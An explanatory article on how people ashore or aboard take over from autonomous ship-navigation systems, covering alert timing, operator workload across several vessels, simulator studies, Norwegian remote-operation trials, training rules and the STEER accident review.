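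Even these distances are too short for good seamanship, because COLREG calls for early action and an officer who starts her turn two minutes before a collision is only one mile from the other ship. If she wanted to turn at 3 miles and needed five minutes to respond, the agent would have to call her at 5.5 miles. It could do that for a large ship, which shows up on radar and AIS at a long distance, but not for a wooden boat that the radar first detects at one mile. Where such boats are common, the ship would have to slow down or keep someone at the controls.

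Wróbel and colleagues also asked the masters about their most stressful call. On average, the masters remembered having 8.1 minutes before it was too late to act and taking 3.1 minutes to respond. That is a comfortable margin on average, but some masters may have had none. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are recollections from a small group. Masters with more experience didn't report faster responses.

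A remote operator could be quicker than these captains because she doesn't have to climb stairs. But the captains had a colleague on the bridge who could tell them what was wrong. In the most stressful situations, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages. When an agent calls an operator, its alert has to serve as both the alarm and the handover.

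Whether a person may leave the controls also depends on whether the agent can calculate how long it will cope. Rødseth and colleagues call automation "constrained" if it can calculate this time and alert the operator that far ahead. If it can cope for a while but can't calculate how long, they call it "partial", and the operator has to judge how long she can be away. An agent could be constrained in open water, where it can detect other ships from far off, and partial among fishing boats.

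Some calls for a person to take over will go unanswered because the link has failed or the operator is ill. Porathe argues that the automation should keep control and carry out a safe action of its own until a person confirms that she has taken over, and should never hand the ship to somebody who isn't ready.

The calculation holds only if the agent detects that it needs help. If it doesn't, the four minutes pass without an alert, and responding faster to alerts makes no difference.

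### One operator, several ships

Owners have a strong financial reason to let each operator watch several ships. MUNIN, a European project on unmanned ships in which Porathe took part, planned for one operator to watch six ships on the open ocean, fewer in complicated waters, and probably only one during mooring. The plan was a design proposal from about a decade ago and didn't establish that one operator could safely handle six ships.

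In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues tested 32 navigators and video gamers in a simulator. Each participant monitored one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes and then had to intervene in two critical events. The automation detected the first event and handed over control, but participants had to detect the second themselves. They had 20 or 60 seconds to act, and some had a decision support system.

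| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| One vessel or three | Worse performance with three |
| 60 seconds or 20 | Worse performance with 20 |
| Decision support or none | Worse performance without it |
| 5 or 30 minutes of monitoring | More effect on boredom than on performance |
| Navigators or gamers | Neither group did better overall |

The result for three vessels is a reason not to assume that operators can simply take on more ships. It doesn't show that three is too many, because people can perform worse and still perform well enough. The time limits were also much shorter than four minutes. With more time, an operator might cope with three ships, or might spend the extra time on the wrong one.

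The small effect of monitoring time offers limited reassurance, because half an hour is short compared with a four-hour watch, let alone months of watches in which nothing happens. Participants in an experiment also expect something to happen.

In a master's thesis, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, 13 participants monitored one, three or six vessels. The interface did not support adequate awareness of more than one. Each group had only about four people, so this is weak evidence about how many ships an operator can monitor, and a better interface might have given a different result. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes trials in which six participants supervised simulated cargo ships through a display built on an ordinary bridge system. It concludes that a system assembled from reliable components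 isn't necessarily usable, partly because of the limits of human perception.

Even an operator who can handle any one of her ships may not be able to handle two at once. Suppose each ship calls for help once a day at a random time, and each call takes 20 minutes:

| Ships per operator | Calls per day | Chance that another ship calls during a given call | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
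| 1 | 1 | 0% | Never |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7% | Every 12 days |
| 6 | 6 | 6.7% | Every 2.5 days |
| 10 | 10 | 11.8% | More than once a day |

Doubling the number of ships from three to six makes overlapping calls to the operator about five times as common. Calls won't always be independent, either, because fog, satellite interference or a faulty software update can affect all the ships within minutes, when the operator is least able to help. But an operator with six ships gets six times as much practice at taking over as an operator with one.

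### What operators do today

The best-known case of one person ashore working with three ships is a limited precedent. In July 2025, the Norwegian company Massterly received approval to operate one vessel from shore, and in October it received approval to give each operator two, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. In February 2026 it began a trial with three: the container ship Yara Birkeland and the cargo vessels Marit and Therese.

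The person who moved ashore is the chief engineer. Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies the technology, points out that this job already involved a lot of monitoring. A bridge team still navigated each ship. Kenneth Vestly, who worked the first three-ship shift, said that "it’s the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". He would lose that dialogue if the crews moved ashore too.

That is nevertheless the plan. The three ships now sail without a chief engineer on board, and the next steps are to move the navigator and then the captain ashore, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. In the fleet system that SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime are developing, the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information from each ship. When one ship has a problem, the screens switch to a full view of it. If several ships have problems at once, another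 shore crew takes over some of those ships. The partners demonstrated the system in the Oslofjord in late May.

Handing a ship to a second crew solves the problem of overlapping calls only if that crew is free and has time to understand the situation. If the first operator takes a minute to realise she can't cope, and the second needs 2.9 minutes to respond, only six seconds of the four minutes are left. A centre should therefore hand over a ship when it expects trouble, for instance before two ships enter narrow channels at the same time.

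Other companies already supervise several vessels with nobody aboard. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (2026), Carsten Haagensen of the marine survey company Ocean Infinity describes a small team ashore that oversees several such vessels doing coastal surveillance in the Middle East. He warns that companies have to design recovery procedures in advance because nobody may be able to reach the vessel quickly. He doesn't report how often the team has to intervene or how often it does so in time.

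A sea trial by Christensen and colleagues came closer to testing the takeover. Five participants imagined being a captain ashore, responsible for ten ferries. When the system detected a problem on one, they had to monitor that ferry and, if necessary, take control at a separate remote-driving station. They overrode a real research vessel in a Norwegian harbour, but the other nine ferries were imaginary. The trial could therefore help the designers improve the handover, but it could not show whether one captain can look after ten ferries.

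### Will officers catch a bad decision?

CORDIS lists a plan but no results yet for the EU-funded study of whether people detect and override faulty automation. The study is a postdoctoral fellowship coordinated from Espoo, Finland, and has three phases. The second is the simulator passage with one deliberately flawed decision. In the third, some participants will receive training in calibrating their trust.

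The project also aims to produce thresholds for when to override an agent, and a procedure modelled on a captain's night orders, the written instructions that tell the officers on watch what to do and when to wake the captain. Similar orders about when to override an agent could be useful even before the thresholds are precise, because an officer with a written instruction to take over when the ship comes within a mile of another vessel doesn't have to wonder whether she is overreacting.

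The study includes only one flawed decision, so the researchers can't tell an officer with good judgement from one who distrusts everything. They would need to include several sound decisions that look odd at first, so that they could also count unnecessary interventions.

The published outline also puts the training last and doesn't mention another flawed passage after it. Without one, the researchers could learn what participants think of the training, but not whether it makes them better at catching mistakes.

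### Practising for failure

There is little direct evidence from ships that practising with staged agent failures improves the calibration of officers' trust. It should at least give them experience of taking over. Four simulator sessions with six takeovers in each would give an officer 24 practice takeovers a year, whereas an officer whose agent needs help once in 2,000 hours takes over less than once a year at sea.

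Officers could also learn the wrong lesson from more practice. In Guo and Yang's model, every failure lowers trust, whatever its cause. An officer who sees the agent fail six times in one afternoon may start to distrust everything it does and interrupt safe manoeuvres. If officers practise only with camera failures, they may learn to watch only the cameras.

Trainers could reduce both risks by pairing each failure with a similar case that the agent handles correctly. For example, the agent could dismiss a faint echo from a wooden boat in one exercise, then correctly dismiss a similar echo from a wave in the next. To check whether the training worked, they would test officers beforehand, soon afterwards and six months later, using failures that hadn't appeared in the exercises. The six-month test matters because the officers will have spent most of that time watching the agent succeed.

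Officers also need to be able to steer once they have taken over. Porathe doubts that remote operators who lost their ship-handling skills long ago could use fully manual control. He suggests that they give the ship a heading and speed, or drag points on its planned route, and keep a joystick for emergencies. Simpler controls would reduce the skill they need. But a heading order relies on the automation that turns the rudder, so it wouldn't help if that automation had failed.

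### What the training rules cover

Under the Code's chapter on manning and training, remote operators should be at least as well qualified as STCW, the existing convention on seafarers' qualifications, requires. They should also have extra training in remote operation and demonstrate that they can do the job. Before working with a particular ship, they should become familiar with its equipment and procedures. Crews aboard should practise emergencies and system failures with the remote operators.

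The chapter doesn't specify how often anyone should steer by hand. It also lets flag states accept remote work in place of sea service when operators renew their certificates. This is convenient for people with shore jobs, but an operator could renew her certificate based on years spent mostly watching automation work. A flag state could close this gap by requiring a minimum number of manual manoeuvres, in a simulator or at sea, before each renewal. Ferry crews on the Bastø Fosen VI were to make regular manual crossings for the same reason.

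In Veitch and colleagues' experiment, the gamers did about as well as the navigators, which suggests that gamers may have useful skills for the console. But the result is too weak to justify dropping seafaring qualifications. If the 32 participants were evenly split, each group had only 16 people, and a comparison of that size can reliably detect only a large difference, of about one standard deviation. The interventions also lasted a minute or less, so they reveal little about the knowledge that an officer uses to avoid trouble an hour ahead.

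Zhang and colleagues' review lists workload, situation awareness, training, skill and teamwork as influences on operators' performance, and describes human reliability in emergencies as a major concern. Operators also need digital skills that traditional seafaring didn't require. A navigator who judges crossings well from the bridge may still misread the screen that shows whether a sensor has failed.

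### What STEER found

The Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, is studying how technology affects people at sea in a project called STEER. The project's first report, *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward*, appeared in early November 2026, and The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026) gives its main findings. Researchers reviewed 471 accidents and other casualties between 2005 and 2025 and found that 43.1 per cent involved at least one human-factor cause connected with equipment or working conditions.

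Technology was the direct cause in only 35 cases. Of these, 89 per cent also involved failures of safety management and 77 per cent involved inadequate resources. When technology played a part in an accident, it was more often because people had misused, misunderstood or ignored a system than because hardware had failed. According to the report, realistic training and familiarisation with the particular vessel are important for using technology safely.

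These findings support the Code's provision that operators should get to know each ship, because general training wouldn't teach an officer which alarm on a particular ship is easy to miss. They are weaker evidence about AI agents, since most ships in those two decades had much simpler systems. We also can't tell from the accident figures how much poor safety management raises the risk, because there is no comparison with safe voyages.

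STEER also found that seafarers object to poor familiarisation, inconsistent displays and too many alarms rather than to technological progress itself. *All hands on tech* (2026), an article about the project in the institute's magazine, Seaways, names skills as one of its three main themes, along with operational safety and wellbeing. It argues that safe operation will depend on how seafarers respond when technology doesn't perform as expected.

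### Crew aboard or operators ashore

Neither place is better for every kind of takeover:

| Situation | Crew aboard | Operators ashore |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls at night | May be asleep and need 20 minutes | Awake at a console, but may be busy with another ship |
| The link fails | Can still take over | Can't see or control the ship |
| A reading looks wrong | Can look out of the window or inspect the machine | Can compare it with other readings |
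| A fire starts | Can fight it, but are in danger themselves | Can use the ship's fixed systems and call for help |
| Nothing happens for days | Get bored far from home | Get bored, but can go home after a shift |

An operator ashore can't do everything that an emergency on a ferry may require. Costa et al. staged one on an uncrewed ferry with a single remote operator, who had only a partial view through the cameras. Three researchers played the passengers, and a dummy in a life vest went overboard halfway across, in mild weather with good visibility and little traffic. Even if a remote operator notices such a fall at once and stops the ferry, he can't throw a lifebuoy and has to rely on the remaining passengers or wait for a rescue boat.

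Supporters of shore operation point to the shortage of officers. SINTEF quotes a 2021 forecast that the world would lack about 89,000 officers by 2026. The new edition of the same industry report estimates this year's shortage at 39,100 and projects that the fleet will need another 113,735 officers by 2030, according to MarineLink's *BIMCO, ICS Report Warns of Possible Shortage of STCW Certified Officers* (2026).

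Moving jobs ashore doesn't reduce that need by itself, because remote operators require the same qualifications. It helps only if each operator looks after more ships or if shore work attracts people who wouldn't go to sea. Giving each operator more ships would involve the workload that Veitch and colleagues found harmful to performance. Attracting new people is more promising. SINTEF mentions that shore work could allow a regular family life and could be open to people who use wheelchairs and may be unable to work aboard.

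Shore supervision is easiest to defend for small, slow vessels that can usually stop safely. One example is Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that inspects the seabed and offshore installations. Norway has certified it, and British and Norwegian authorities worked together to let it operate in UK waters, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026). Losing contact with it would be a much smaller problem than losing contact with a loaded container ship in a busy strait.

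For larger ships, the case for keeping people aboard is still stronger. A crew can act when the link fails, and there is little evidence that one operator can safely navigate several ships. Moving one job ashore at a time, as on the Norwegian ships, is a sensible compromise. The captain has to move last, because under IMO's Code the captain should be on board if anyone else is.

A crew that stays aboard as a backup will also lose practice, so its presence alone doesn't make the ship safe. It does let the company collect the evidence it needs, by recording each time the crew steps in, how much time was left, and whether an operator ashore had noticed the problem. If the operators ashore repeatedly notice too late, the company should keep the crew aboard, even if the ship has never had an accident.
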